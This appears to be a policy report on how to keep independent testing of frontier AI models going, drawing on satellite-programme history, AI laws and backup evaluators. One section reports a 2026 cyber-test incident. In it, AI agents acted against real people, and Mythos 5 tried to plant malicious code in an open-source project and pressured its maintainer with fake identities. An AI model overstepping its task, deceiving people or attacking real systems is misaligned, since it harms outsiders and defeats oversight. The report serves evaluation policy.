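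The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It suggests having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's work. Their government contracts restrict outside jobs, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. But they do depend on the government, so the proposal would not help an evaluator whose problems come from the government.

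### How Landsat nearly went dark

Landsat had its own law in the 1980s and still almost stopped. The weather agency NOAA began operating it in 1983 but had no use for pictures of land. Williamson estimates in *The Landsat Legacy* that the system cost $25 million to $40 million a year to run, and that sales could recover only about $10 million of that. The federal government was the biggest customer, but no single agency would commit to paying the rest. The US centre has a similar problem, because hospitals, banks and the armed forces all benefit from its work while its money comes through a standards institute.

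The Reagan administration wanted a private company to take over Landsat. Three studies for the Commerce Department did not support the idea, but Congress agreed to it in 1984, partly because it feared the administration would otherwise cancel the programme. Congress promised a subsidy in the new law, and the operator, EOSAT, was to help pay for two new satellites, Landsat 6 and Landsat 7. Congress and the administration then argued about the subsidy until 1987, and eventually agreed to build only Landsat 6.

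Landsats 4 and 5 came closest to being shut down in 1989, when NOAA had requested no money to run them and Congress had provided enough for only half the budget year. NOAA told EOSAT to switch off both satellites at the end of March. Vice President Dan Quayle, who chaired the National Space Council, found emergency money. In each of the next two years, Congress again provided half of what was needed and expected the agencies that used the images to find the rest.

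The 1984 law guaranteed access only in the sense that EOSAT had to sell its basic images to everyone on the same terms. It put no limit on the price, and most scientists could not afford the images.

By 1990 the head of NOAA was telling Congress that the commercial plan could not work as first conceived. Military planners had found Landsat images useful in the Gulf War, climate researchers wanted the long record, and officials worried about leaving the market to France's SPOT satellites. In October 1992 Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act, which returned Landsat to government. The act named NASA and the Defense Department as joint managers of Landsat 7 and authorised roughly equal funding from each.

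This arrangement lasted fourteen months. In 1993 Landsat 6 failed to reach orbit. The Defense Department wanted a sharper camera on Landsat 7, which would have added $400 million to a programme already expected to cost $880 million, and NASA could not afford its share of the extra ground equipment. That December the Defense Department pulled out. It gave NASA $90 million towards the satellite, but the law set no penalty for leaving and did not provide for a substitute partner. A new presidential plan in 1994 divided the work among three civilian agencies. Williamson thought this arrangement was still vulnerable to budget votes and changes of leadership.

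Landsat 7 did not launch until 1999. Before then, the programme depended mainly on Landsat 5, which was launched in 1984 with a design life of three years and was still working when Landsat 7 reached orbit. If Landsat 5 had failed in 1995, the 1992 law would not have prevented a gap of several years.

### The parts of the 1992 law that held

The cheaper duties in the law have lasted better. One requires the Interior Department to store, maintain and upgrade a basic global collection of land images and to give people timely access to it. This met a practical need, because many early tapes had been sitting in poor conditions at a NASA centre. The archive has stayed open under presidents of both parties. The law isn't the only reason, since the Geological Survey wanted the images anyway and storing them costs far less than replacing a satellite. But it did settle which department was responsible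 for the archive, something that had not been settled for the satellites.

Congress also made it very hard to sell the weather satellites. The Reagan administration had tried to sell them, along with Landsat, in 1983. Foreign governments warned that they would start charging for weather data they had always supplied free, and both chambers of Congress formally opposed the sale. The law now forbids the president and every other official to make any effort to sell or lease the system. Even if circumstances change and a sale appears to be in the national interest, Congress must first repeal the ban.

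The ban has held for more than thirty years, but it did not stop NOAA from nearly running out of polar satellites in the 2010s. Officials can obey a ban by doing nothing, but replacing an ageing satellite takes several budgets in a row, a working rocket and competent managers. An equivalent for AI might forbid officials to destroy the US centre's test records or give up ownership of them. It would cost almost nothing and probably work, though it wouldn't produce any new tests.

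Private satellite operators also have duties under their licences. They must offer a foreign government the basic images of its own territory on reasonable terms. Under a 1994 policy, they must keep records of what they told their satellites to photograph. Commerce Department rules have also required them to offer basic images to the national archive before deleting them.

This last condition would suit AI developers and evaluators well. The company keeps its property for as long as it has a use for it, and the public gets a last chance to save it. But somebody has to accept the offer, and an archive that lacked money or suitable computers would have to decline.

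### Longer budgets, and what they can't fix

The EU funds Copernicus, its programme behind the Sentinel satellites, for seven years at a time. A 2021 regulation set aside about €5.4 billion for 2021 to 2027 and made free, full and open data the general rule, with exceptions for security and for data that belongs to others. The EU still approves spending every year, but it starts from an agreed total. A hostile government in one member state cannot cancel Copernicus in a single budget vote, as it could cancel a national programme.

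Funding could not prevent every interruption. A power fault ended the radar satellite Sentinel-1B's observations in December 2021. The EU had the money and a replacement satellite, but the replacement did not launch until December 2024, partly because Europe's new rocket had failed in 2022. For those three years, the EU had only one of the two radar satellites it had planned on. The programme's current funding also ends in 2027, and its supporters have to win renewal every seven years.

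American government satellites need new funding from Congress every year. In May 2025 the White House asked Congress to end OCO-2 and OCO-3, two working NASA missions that measure carbon dioxide from orbit. David Crisp, who helped design them, told NPR that they cost about $750 million to build and launch and about $15 million a year to run. NASA staff began to plan the shutdown before Congress had voted. OCO-2 would have burnt up in the atmosphere, so a later government could not have restarted it.

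In the same request, the White House called Landsat Next, a planned set of three satellites, "gold-plated" and told NASA to look for cheaper ways of continuing the images. Congress has declared in law that it wants Landsat's record to continue, and the White House felt obliged to say how it would do this for less. No such law covers the carbon missions, and the White House offered no replacement for them. Landsat also has far more users, so the law may not be the main reason for the difference. Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts to NASA's science budget in January 2026, but that decision covered only one year.

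### What now binds AI developers

Of the main AI laws in Europe and the American states, only the EU's gives a public body a right to test models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. When its AI Office evaluates a model, the office may demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

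This gives the AI Office the power to test but doesn't require it to, so the Office could test nothing for years and still be within the law. The Act does require a foreign developer's representative in the EU to keep a model's technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, but the developer is allowed to delete the model itself.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, comes closer to guaranteeing a minimum service. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". But a developer may go ahead without external evaluators if it searched early and found nobody suitable, or if its model is about as safe as one that has already passed. The first exception is a serious flaw for continuity because the duty lapses when evaluators are scarce, which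 is when the public needs it most.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires reporting. Large developers must publish a safety framework, explain any significant change to it within 30 days, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. When they release a model, they must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing its risks. The public could therefore learn that no independent evaluator had tested a model, but only when it was released. If a developer redacts part of a published document, it must keep the full version for five years.

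New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar duties and a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would also have required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for outsiders to repeat them, for as long as the model was in use and five years afterwards. This was the best preservation rule in any of the American bills, but the final law follows California's more closely and seems to have dropped it.

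From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of whether they have followed the law and their own frameworks. If one auditor closes, the developer has to find another, so the duty doesn't depend on any particular organisation. But the auditor may never run a dangerous-capability test, and the company chooses and pays the auditor.

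None of these laws appears to require a developer to warn the public before it ends an outside evaluator's access, or to keep a retired model so that somebody can test it again. Congress could also override the state laws all at once. Roll Call reports that Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a larger bill that would put the US centre into law and override many state AI laws. Depending on what the bill says about developers, it could protect the centre while removing the state laws' protections.

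Older industries have much firmer rules. Charnock and colleagues cite American laws that let inspectors into nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses. Nuclear operators must give resident inspectors an office. Banks pay fees that fund their federal examiners, so the examiners don't depend on Congress for their yearly budget. A slaughterhouse cannot legally sell most meat across state lines without inspection, so the meat industry has a strong reason to want inspectors at work.

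Applying the slaughterhouse rule to AI would make developers powerful allies of the evaluators, because no developer could release a model without them. It would also let the government block any model by withholding evaluators. Executive Order 14409 expressly avoids mandatory licensing, and after the events of 2026 developers would understandably fear it. Fees like those that banks pay seem safer to adopt.

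### A model clause

A legislature could enact the following clause. Failing that, a developer and two evaluators could sign it as a contract, with a university or public archive keeping the records.

1. Minimum service: The developer gives the evaluator at least 20 business days with each major model before release, including a version that does not refuse harmful requests. The evaluator tests for help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. It publishes its scores by the day of release, or announces a delay of no more than 90 days so that somebody can repair a specific flaw.
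2. Notice: Anyone who intends to end or reduce this service publishes the reasons 180 days ahead. If the law forces an earlier stop, they announce it within two working days.
3. Handover: During the notice period the evaluator and its successor test the same models. The developer keeps those models available until the successor has published its first results.
4. Archive: Every three months the evaluator deposits its tests, transcripts, scores and code with the custodian, sealed where necessary. Nobody deletes this material without first offering it to the custodian. The developer keeps every tested model for five years after withdrawing it.
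5. Successor: The parties name a successor at the start, with a different funder and in a different country. It takes over if the evaluator publishes no scores for two major models in a row.
6. Remedy: Before the first test, the developer pays a share of one year's costs for the successor into a trust, which releases the money when the successor takes over. If nobody independent has tested a model, the developer says so prominently when releasing it. Either evaluator can ask a court to enforce the clause.

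The clause avoids "may" and "as appropriate" because officials have already exploited the discretion such words give them. It counts missed models rather than asking anyone to judge whether the evaluator is still doing a good job. The count is crude, but it leaves much less to argue about. An announced delay would count as a miss only after its 90 days had run out.

If the successor cost as much as the US centre does now, five developers would each make a single payment of $2 million into the trust. The trust stops a developer from withholding the money after an unwelcome result. Developers would probably object more to the 20 days than to the payment, since some evaluators now get only three. Companies can refuse to sign a contract, so it may take a law to impose the full clause. A version that some companies accept, perhaps with only the notice, archive and successor terms, would still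 be better than nothing.

Suppose Congress gives the US centre no money from next October. The centre could not keep its promise of 180 days' notice, because a federal agency generally cannot commit money that Congress hasn't provided. Staff would leave, and the overlap might never happen. But the custodian would have records no more than three months old, and the trust would pay the successor for a year. The clause would therefore allow another evaluator to continue the work, provided that somebody finds lasting funding within the year. A yearly fee on developers, set in law, would remove that deadline unless the legislature repealed the fee.

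The clause works best when a director is dismissed, because the duties belong to the organisation, not the director. A new director who wanted to stop publishing would have to break the clause openly. If it had applied when officials halted the US centre's reports in June 2026, the successor organisation would have taken over by September at the latest, because Anthropic and OpenAI both released major models that month. Congress could also give the director a fixed term, but American courts have been weakening such protections for years. The clause has a gap here too, because a government could classify the scores, and no contract can force an official to publish classified material. The successor organisation would need its own tests and access, so it should not be another part of the same government.

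The clause cannot survive an export order. Under an order like the one that barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June, the developer would have to cut off a British evaluator at once, and a court would not make it break federal law to honour a contract. Writing the clause into state or European law would not lift the order. Unless the successor was American and kept its access, the public would get only an announcement within two working days and whatever results the custodian already held. Congress, however, could write an exemption for named evaluators into the export-control law, which would bind the Commerce Department as no agreement with a developer can.

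## Arranging for evaluators to cover for one another

Naming a successor in a contract helps only if the successor can start work soon after the original evaluator stops. Agencies that run weather satellites have faced the same problem, and since 1978 they have sometimes dealt with it by lending each other satellites. AI evaluators have an international network, but its members don't seem to have agreed to step in for one another.

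### How weather agencies lend satellites

A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator and always covers the same third or so of the globe. Forecasters use its frequent pictures to follow storms. If it fails, no other satellite can take over until somebody moves one into position.

The United States normally keeps two of these satellites, one for each coast. A rocket failure destroyed a planned replacement in 1986, and GOES-6 failed in 1989. That left only GOES-7, which NOAA moved to a position midway between the coasts. Europe moved a spare older satellite, Meteosat-3, over the western Atlantic in August 1991. In January 1993 its operators began moving it about one degree further west each day until both American coasts were in view, according to ESA's *European weather satellite moves closer to United States* (1993).

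In its new position, Meteosat-3 was out of sight of its ground station in Germany. The European Space Agency (ESA) therefore had a relay station built in Virginia and linked it to the German control centre. European staff kept flying the satellite, and American forecasters got the images free. Meteosat-3 stayed until GOES-8 took over in 1995, according to ESA (2018). The United States had helped Europe in a similar way in 1985, when Meteosat-2 could no longer relay readings from instruments on the ground.

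Japan needed help a decade later because it had lost a new satellite in a failed launch in 1999, and the old one, GMS-5, was short of fuel and had trouble taking pictures. In May 2002 the United States agreed to lend GOES-9, which was in storage in orbit. NOAA (2002) acknowledged that GOES-9 did not meet American forecasting requirements, but expected its data to be comparable to those from GMS-5.

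NOAA took its GOES-9 satellite out of storage on 14 April 2003, and Japanese forecasters began using it 38 days later, on 22 May (NOAA, 2003). Only six hours passed between GMS-5's last observation and the first broadcast based on GOES-9, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *GMS Monthly Operations Report* (2003). But the whole arrangement took a year. Before the loan could start, a ground station in Alaska needed an upgrade to control a satellite over the western Pacific.

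Japan paid for the upgrade and the running costs. Repositioning GOES-9 cost 900 million yen, or $7.7 million, according to a Japanese official cited in Stars and Stripes' *U.S. satellite takes over weather reporting duties in Japan*. The United States also benefited from the loan, because GOES-9 covered American territories and ships in the Pacific, and the Alaskan station could take over if the main American one failed.

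When the two countries made the agreement, Japan planned to launch a replacement in the summer of 2003. The replacement entered service on 28 June 2005, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency (2025), so Japan relied on the borrowed satellite for 25 months.

### The rules behind the loans

The agencies plan for such failures through the Coordination Group for Meteorological Satellites (CGMS). Its contingency working group dates from 1992 and is still active, according to CGMS's *Working Group III*. At its first meeting, the group concluded that no single operator could guarantee its service in all circumstances. Two years later it agreed on a strategy called "help your neighbour", which CGMS (2007) set out in detail.

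The plan defines the minimum coverage in terms that anyone can check. For example, forecasters must have images of every place within 50 degrees of the equator, taken from no more than 70 degrees off the vertical. A contingency begins as soon as an operator can't provide a critical service or expects that it soon won't be able to. The members now revise their list of promised observations every year, according to CGMS (2025).

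Compatible formats let forecasters use a borrowed satellite without replacing their equipment. Japan, for example, converted GOES-9 data into formats its users could already read. But compatibility doesn't help if the satellite is in the wrong place. Japan and China considered covering for each other in 1998, but their satellites' fields of view overlapped by only 70%.

The members also discussed how many spare satellites they needed. A spare for every position would be simple but expensive, so they considered sharing. Suppose four operators each have a 10% chance of losing their only satellite in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one region loses its cover is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If the operators share one spare, which also has a 10% chance of failing, a region goes uncovered when two or more satellites fail (5.2%) or when exactly one fails and so does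 the spare (29.2% × 10%, or 2.9%). The total is about 8%, compared with about 4% for four separate spares, so one shared spare provides most of the benefit. As with evaluators, a shared cause of failure would make these figures much worse.

A satellite operator in trouble has to ask for help immediately, and the others should try "in good faith" to find a solution. No operator has to lend a satellite, but one that does keeps flying it, while the borrower looks after its own users and makes every effort to launch a replacement. The owner also tries to follow the borrower's data-sharing policy, so that users elsewhere notice as little change as possible.

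Individual agreements settle who pays for cover. In 2005 the United States and Japan promised each other up to a year of free cover if either lost a satellite and had no spare, according to NOAA (2005). The agreement was to take effect only once Japan had two working satellites, so that both sides would have something to lend. A year would have covered less than half of the GOES-9 loan, but a time limit gives the borrower a reason to replace its satellite quickly.

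Users can come to depend on temporary help that has no firm end date. Eumetsat, the European weather satellite organisation, provided cover over the Indian Ocean that it always regarded as temporary. When it planned to stop in 2017, the US Air Force objected, according to SpaceNews, and Eumetsat eventually agreed to send another ageing satellite.

### When partners could fill only part of the gap

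Europe's radar satellite Sentinel-1B failed on 23 December 2021, leaving only its twin, Sentinel-1A. Each satellite passes over the same ground every 12 days, so together they could image a place every six. ESA's managers looked for ways to get more use out of Sentinel-1A, but it was already working close to its limit. *Sentinel-1 Overall Mission Status* (Potin, Colin and colleagues, 2022) reports that ESA added passes over volcanoes, earthquake zones and Antarctica. Sentinel-1A still missed about 9% of the earthquake zones it was meant to cover.

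Canada helped monitor sea ice. The EU took much more data from the Canadian satellite Radarsat-2, and Canada's newer radar satellites observed icy areas more often. The EU reserved partners' data for the most critical services, according to BELSPO's *Mission ends for Copernicus Sentinel-1B satellite* (2022). Representatives of those services told a review that the services could continue but that some had got worse, according to ESA's *Sentinel-1 Mission Status Report 405* (2022).

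Researchers had fewer options. Ben Wallis, who studies glaciers at Leeds University, said the other radar satellites covered much less ground, did not provide free data and served national interests first. His comments appear in *EU loses an eye in the sky on climate change*, a POLITICO article republished on e-mc2.gr.

The damage was very uneven. Part of Alaska's Yukon-Kuskokwim Delta got no Sentinel-1 image in the summer of 2022 until 15 August, according to the Alaska Satellite Facility's *Sentinel-1 Mission*. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) reports that from 2022 to 2024, researchers had a usable radar image of 35 Russian ports in only 68% of months. The average for 2016 to 2024 was 87%, which implies about 96% before the failure. At 215 European ports, coverage stayed at about 96% throughout. The EU had protected coverage of its own region, which is what it built the satellites for.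 An AI institute that stands in for another would probably put its own country's questions first too.

In May 2022, ESA planned to launch the replacement, Sentinel-1C, in April 2023. The Vega-C rocket failure later in 2022 delayed the launch by 20 months, until the return to flight described in CNES's *Vega-C makes a comeback with the launch of Sentinel-1C*. Sentinel-1C began regular observations on 26 March 2025, 39 months after the satellite it replaced had failed.

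### The international network of AI institutes

Ten governments and the bodies they had set up to test AI formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. CEPA lists the founding members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The members agreed in the network's *Mission Statement* to align their research, testing and guidance.

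The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science took its current name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network has since met in Seoul and issued a document on good practice, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

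Members have also run joint tests. Testers from the US, the UK and Singapore led the first, in November 2024, on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, and found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered other languages and AI agents. This work would help a stand-in produce scores that match the original evaluator's. But the institutes could consult each other, so the exercises did not show whether one could do another's job alone.

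The network's public announcements do not appear to include any promise that members will cover for one another. Few members could cover for another in testing the strongest closed models. CEPA reports that the UK institute was the only non-American body to get access to Claude Mythos Preview. If Britain lost its institute, the network would lose its coordinator and perhaps its only tester of such models outside the United States. The US centre might be able to run the missing tests, but its results for American models would not be public.

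The UK institute could stand in for the US centre only if the US government allowed it. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that its partnership with the US government was "very robust". Yet in September the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. NOAA had its own reason to help Japan, since it also wanted to watch storms in the Pacific. An agreement on AI would be easier to reach if the United States also benefited, for example by getting extra British staff for its tests during a busy month.

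### What a stand-in needs before it starts

Testing before release lasts a few weeks at most, so a stand-in evaluator would have to sign contracts and train staff before it was needed.

Security clearances can take months, so staff who might take over classified tests should be cleared in advance, and the governments involved must agree to accept each other's vetting. Britain and the United States already share intelligence, so this would be easier for them than for most pairs of members. Other members could still take over unclassified tests.

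**Access contracts** can take just as long to arrange, as the EU's cybersecurity agency found with Mythos 5. A developer's contract with the original evaluator could name the stand-in and give it the same access if that evaluator stops work. Otherwise the stand-in would have to negotiate access in the weeks before a launch, when the developer's staff are busiest.

Some **common tools** already exist, since many evaluators use Inspect. The stand-in would also need the test networks, the exact settings and a budget for computing power, especially for the longest simulated attacks.

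**Trained staff** are the hardest to find at short notice. Two people from each institute could spend a few weeks a year running the other institute's tests. They would learn unwritten details, such as which error messages to ignore. If an evaluator closed, its stand-in could also hire people who had worked there, as Climate Central did with Adam Smith.

Even a well-prepared stand-in may have no time to spare, much as Sentinel-1A had almost no spare capacity. CGMS tells operators to decide in advance which products they would keep if they could not supply them all. An AI evaluator might keep one hacking test, one biological test and one chemical test per model, and postpone everything else.

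### Who could step in from outside the institutes

Non-profits and companies could cover some of this work. The table compares what they could do, judging by the tests they already run. Their finances are only partly public.

| Body | Main source of money | Who grants access | What it could take over within a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors | Developers | Tests of long software tasks, and attacks on a company's monitoring |
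| Apollo Research | Grants, and probably clients | Developers | Its existing tests for deception |
| SecureBio | Donors and contracts | Developers, or a government client | Its existing biology tests |
| Commercial testers, such as Irregular and Scale AI | Clients, including developers | Developers, or a government client | Hacking or chemistry tests that they already run |
| Audit firms | The company under audit | The same company | Checks on whether a company followed its own policy |
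| University laboratories | Research grants | Nobody, if the model is open-weight | Public tests on open-weight models |
| Federally funded research centres | The US government | The government, if developers agree | Some classified tests, with no public results |

Together they could cover most of the main dangers, but none of them could replace the UK institute on its own. Even within its own field, an organisation may be unable to do new work quickly, as Apollo found with Opus 4.6. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack the full range of skills form consortia or hire subcontractors. A consortium would also need to agree, before an emergency, on who would combine its members' results into one judgement.

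Funding affects whether the public can trust an evaluator that stands in for another. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about assessors who work inside AI companies. They want these assessors to have full editorial control, no significant other business with the companies, and no payment that depends on the findings. Scale AI would probably fail the condition on other business because it also works for leading developers. METR would probably pass, although it relies on developers for access to their models.

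The signatories want companies to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them disclose where they disagree. This would also make it easier for the others to cover if one organisation left, because they would already know the company's systems.

A developer should not choose the stand-in after an evaluator leaves, because it could pick one that tends to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors. In an emergency, though, the waiting period could rule out some of the few people with the right experience.

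The Federation of American Scientists proposes four federally funded research centres as second assessors for the US government's classified tests:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

All four centres have worked on AI and cybersecurity and have secure buildings and technical staff. The federation models its plan on FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies. An outside assessor examines the service, and the agency makes the final decision. The extra step would take time and money, but the federation considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts with the Defense Department.

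The centres would be poor substitutes for a public evaluator because their tests would be classified. If officials told the NSA to stop testing, they could also tell the centres to stop.

Other potential stand-ins also depend on the same few people and organisations, so one event could stop several of them.

| Event | Who would have to stop |
|---|---|
| A developer ends outside testing | Everyone, for that developer's closed models |
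| The US government bars foreigners from a model | The UK institute, Apollo's foreign staff, and foreign staff at American evaluators |
| Officials stop federal bodies from publishing | The US centre and the research centres, as far as the public is concerned |
| Large donors withdraw | METR, SecureBio and perhaps Apollo |
| Developers cut their testing budgets | Commercial testers and audit firms |

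METR and the UK institute would be well suited to cover for each other because they have different funders and operate under different governments. But neither could help if a developer stopped all outside testing.

### A yearly exercise

Under its contingency plan, CGMS (2019) checks every year whether its members' current and planned satellites can still provide the promised observations. If they can't, its working group recommends ways to reduce the risk. AI evaluators could begin with a similar review on paper, but they should also rehearse the loss of an evaluator, because a paper review might not reveal that a password has expired or that only one person knows how to start a test network.

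A real model release would make the best rehearsal.

1. At the start of the year, the evaluators list the questions that somebody outside each developer must be able to answer by release day. They name a stand-in for every test.
2. When a developer offers a major new model for testing, the organisers draw lots to decide which evaluator is "lost". Nobody knows the result in advance.
3. The "lost" evaluator tests the model as usual, so the public misses nothing. It seals its scores and answers no questions from the stand-in.
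4. The stand-in gets access under its standing contract, opens one batch of the sealed tests and runs them in the same period.
5. On release day, somebody from neither organisation compares the results and publishes a short report, without the test questions.

The stand-in should fail the exercise if it misses the deadline, needs help from the "lost" evaluator or gets a substantially different score. It should also fail if it has to drop its own tests to finish, because the public would then lose those tests instead. A developer's refusal to take part should count as a failure too, since a real stand-in would face the same refusal.

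| What happens in the exercise | Likely weakness |
|---|---|
| The developer takes a week to open an account | The contract doesn't name the stand-in |
| The stand-in has to phone the "lost" evaluator | The written instructions are incomplete |
| The scores differ by more than chance would explain | The settings or software differ |
| The stand-in misses some of its own tests | It has no spare staff or computing power |
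| The stand-in gets results but can't release them | It has no permission to publish |

Chance can explain large differences in scores. If each evaluator makes 100 independent attempts and the model succeeds about half the time, their scores will differ by up to about 14 percentage points in 95% of cases. The simulated network attacks give even less precise results. Mythos Preview completed one of these attacks in 3 of 10 attempts. If a stand-in evaluator had seen it succeed once or five times in 10, the difference could still have been due to chance. For tests like that, the organisers should also compare how many steps the model completed in each attempt.

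After a few successful exercises, the organisers could make them harder by assuming that a whole country's evaluators had lost access at once. They should also rehearse losing the UK institute as coordinator, with another member running the exercise.

When an exercise fails, the repair should have a deadline. Weather agencies can allow a year because new satellites take so long to build. Expired passwords and missing contract clauses are much quicker to fix, so evaluators could repeat the failed part of the exercise within three months, before many more models come out.

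## Deciding how much duplication is worth its cost and risk

To take over at short notice, a backup evaluator needs a login to a developer's systems, some secret tests and staff who know what the latest models can do. It could also lose or leak the login, the tests or what its staff know. Adding evaluators therefore reduces the chance that evaluation is interrupted but increases the chance of a leak. It also requires more money, specialists and developers' time. The evaluators may contradict one another, and a developer that can choose among them may pick the most lenient.

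### What an extra evaluator can leak

Split keys limit the damage if one holder of a secret test is careless. Dangerous findings are harder to protect because they are in people's heads. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can retrain a model and study its safety classifiers learns how to get around them, which is knowledge attackers would want. Evaluators who work for several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

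The most detailed study of these risks is the think tank RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The researchers drew on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, from AI companies, evaluators, cybersecurity and government. Google supported the project. The study covers only companies and independent researchers that test closed models, not government testers.

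Hurel and colleagues found weaknesses at every stage of access:

- Granting: developers decide case by case, with no shared standard for how much access a given test needs or how secure the evaluator must be.
- Monitoring: thieves can use an evaluator's stolen login to get at the model, and companies disclose few incidents from which others could learn.
- Revoking: an evaluator's account may go on working after the test has ended. Access to the computers that run a model is the hardest kind to detect and withdraw.

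The researchers rated the risks of seven kinds of access to a model. They rated permission to change the model's internals as the most dangerous, because an intruder could tamper with the model. They rated sending it questions and seeing its test results as the least dangerous overall, though a rival could still use large numbers of its answers to train an imitation. The ratings are based on expert opinion, and the researchers call them indicative.

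Most of the remedies are standard in cybersecurity. Logins should expire automatically, and evaluators should use hardware security keys. Somebody should review each session's logs, look for dormant accounts and work through a checklist when the test ends. Hurel and colleagues also recommend vetting evaluators, checking their security before they get access, and requiring them to report breaches. A large evaluator could do all this easily, but a university group of four might struggle.

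The study's closest example to a real leak by an evaluator is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the complete model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Those researchers received the model's files, which evaluators working through an interface never do. The study's other examples, such as login tokens stolen from a sales chatbot, did not involve evaluators. The lack of a closer example is mildly reassuring, but few companies would publicise a leak.

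### The test that reached real people

A test site can also do harm without leaking anything. On 28 July 2026 the UK institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system during a hacking test. AI agents on that system had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran one challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, the model took actions that went beyond its task. Staff counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. Staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

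The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It had judged this acceptable for earlier models and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the model to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules, but it misbehaved in some runs without that mistake too. General network security monitoring raised the alarm, and nobody had built a system to watch the test as it ran.

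Anthropic's account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), agrees on the main facts. It reports misbehaviour in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five, and says internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company judged the conduct to be severe overreach and dishonesty. The one-in-five rate is a poor guide to other tests because it comes from a single difficult and partly faulty challenge.

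A new test site would face the same problem even if it left out Mythos 5. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the challenge in simulation for the institute (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, for reasons that did not hold up. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. The institute now holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves (AISI, October 2026).

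Every added site that runs such tests therefore needs its own controls on internet access, live monitoring by a person or system, and a way to search its old records. The institute had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic had to search far more for four incidents of its own, in which Claude models got into outsiders' real systems. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January 2026, which it found only in August. It then searched 481 million transcripts.

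Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that all four of the company's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. A misconfiguration had connected a supposedly sealed test to the internet. Six evaluators who bought that test would all have had the same fault.

The July accident also led the institute to pause its highest-risk cyber tests, and it could not resume most of its work until the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both came out during the two-month pause. The pause was partial, since the institute still tested Astra before its launch. But the US centre had already stopped reporting on American models, and the accident left the public relying more heavily on private evaluators.

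### What a serious evaluation costs

Nobody seems to have published the full cost of an evaluation, but the US centre's budget allows a rough estimate. At $10 million a year, the centre had received about $26 million by early May 2026. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, which comes to no more than $650,000 each. It probably spent less than this on a typical evaluation because the money also paid for guidance, but the figure leaves out whatever developers and contractors paid for themselves.

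| Item | Time or cost |
|---|---|
| Building the UK institute's first sets of tests | Thousands of staff hours |
| Testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release (the UK institute and Apollo) | Less than a week each |
| The longest tests before release | More than 20 working days |
| METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents | Eight weeks at first, with an option to extend |
| One unpublished software flaw for a harder hacking test | $50,000 to $100,000 |
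| Ten attempts at the longest simulated network attack | About $10,000, at an illustrative $10 per million tokens |

The first figure comes from AISI in 2024, and the tests have become more elaborate since. On these numbers, people and test-writing cost much more than running a finished test once. A second evaluator is therefore cheap if it borrows the first one's tests, but it inherits their faults. One frontier AI company suggested another saving to EquiStamp, the contractor that was thinking of buying software flaws. Axios reported that the company said its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. The test would then run on systems belonging to strangers.

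Specialists are harder to find than money. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic engaged it for its own four incidents, and the UK institute planned to use it for an outside review of the July test. Three organisations wanted to use the same small non-profit within a few months, and a fourth might have had to wait. If founding another evaluator means hiring three of METR's best investigators, both organisations may end up weaker than METR is now.

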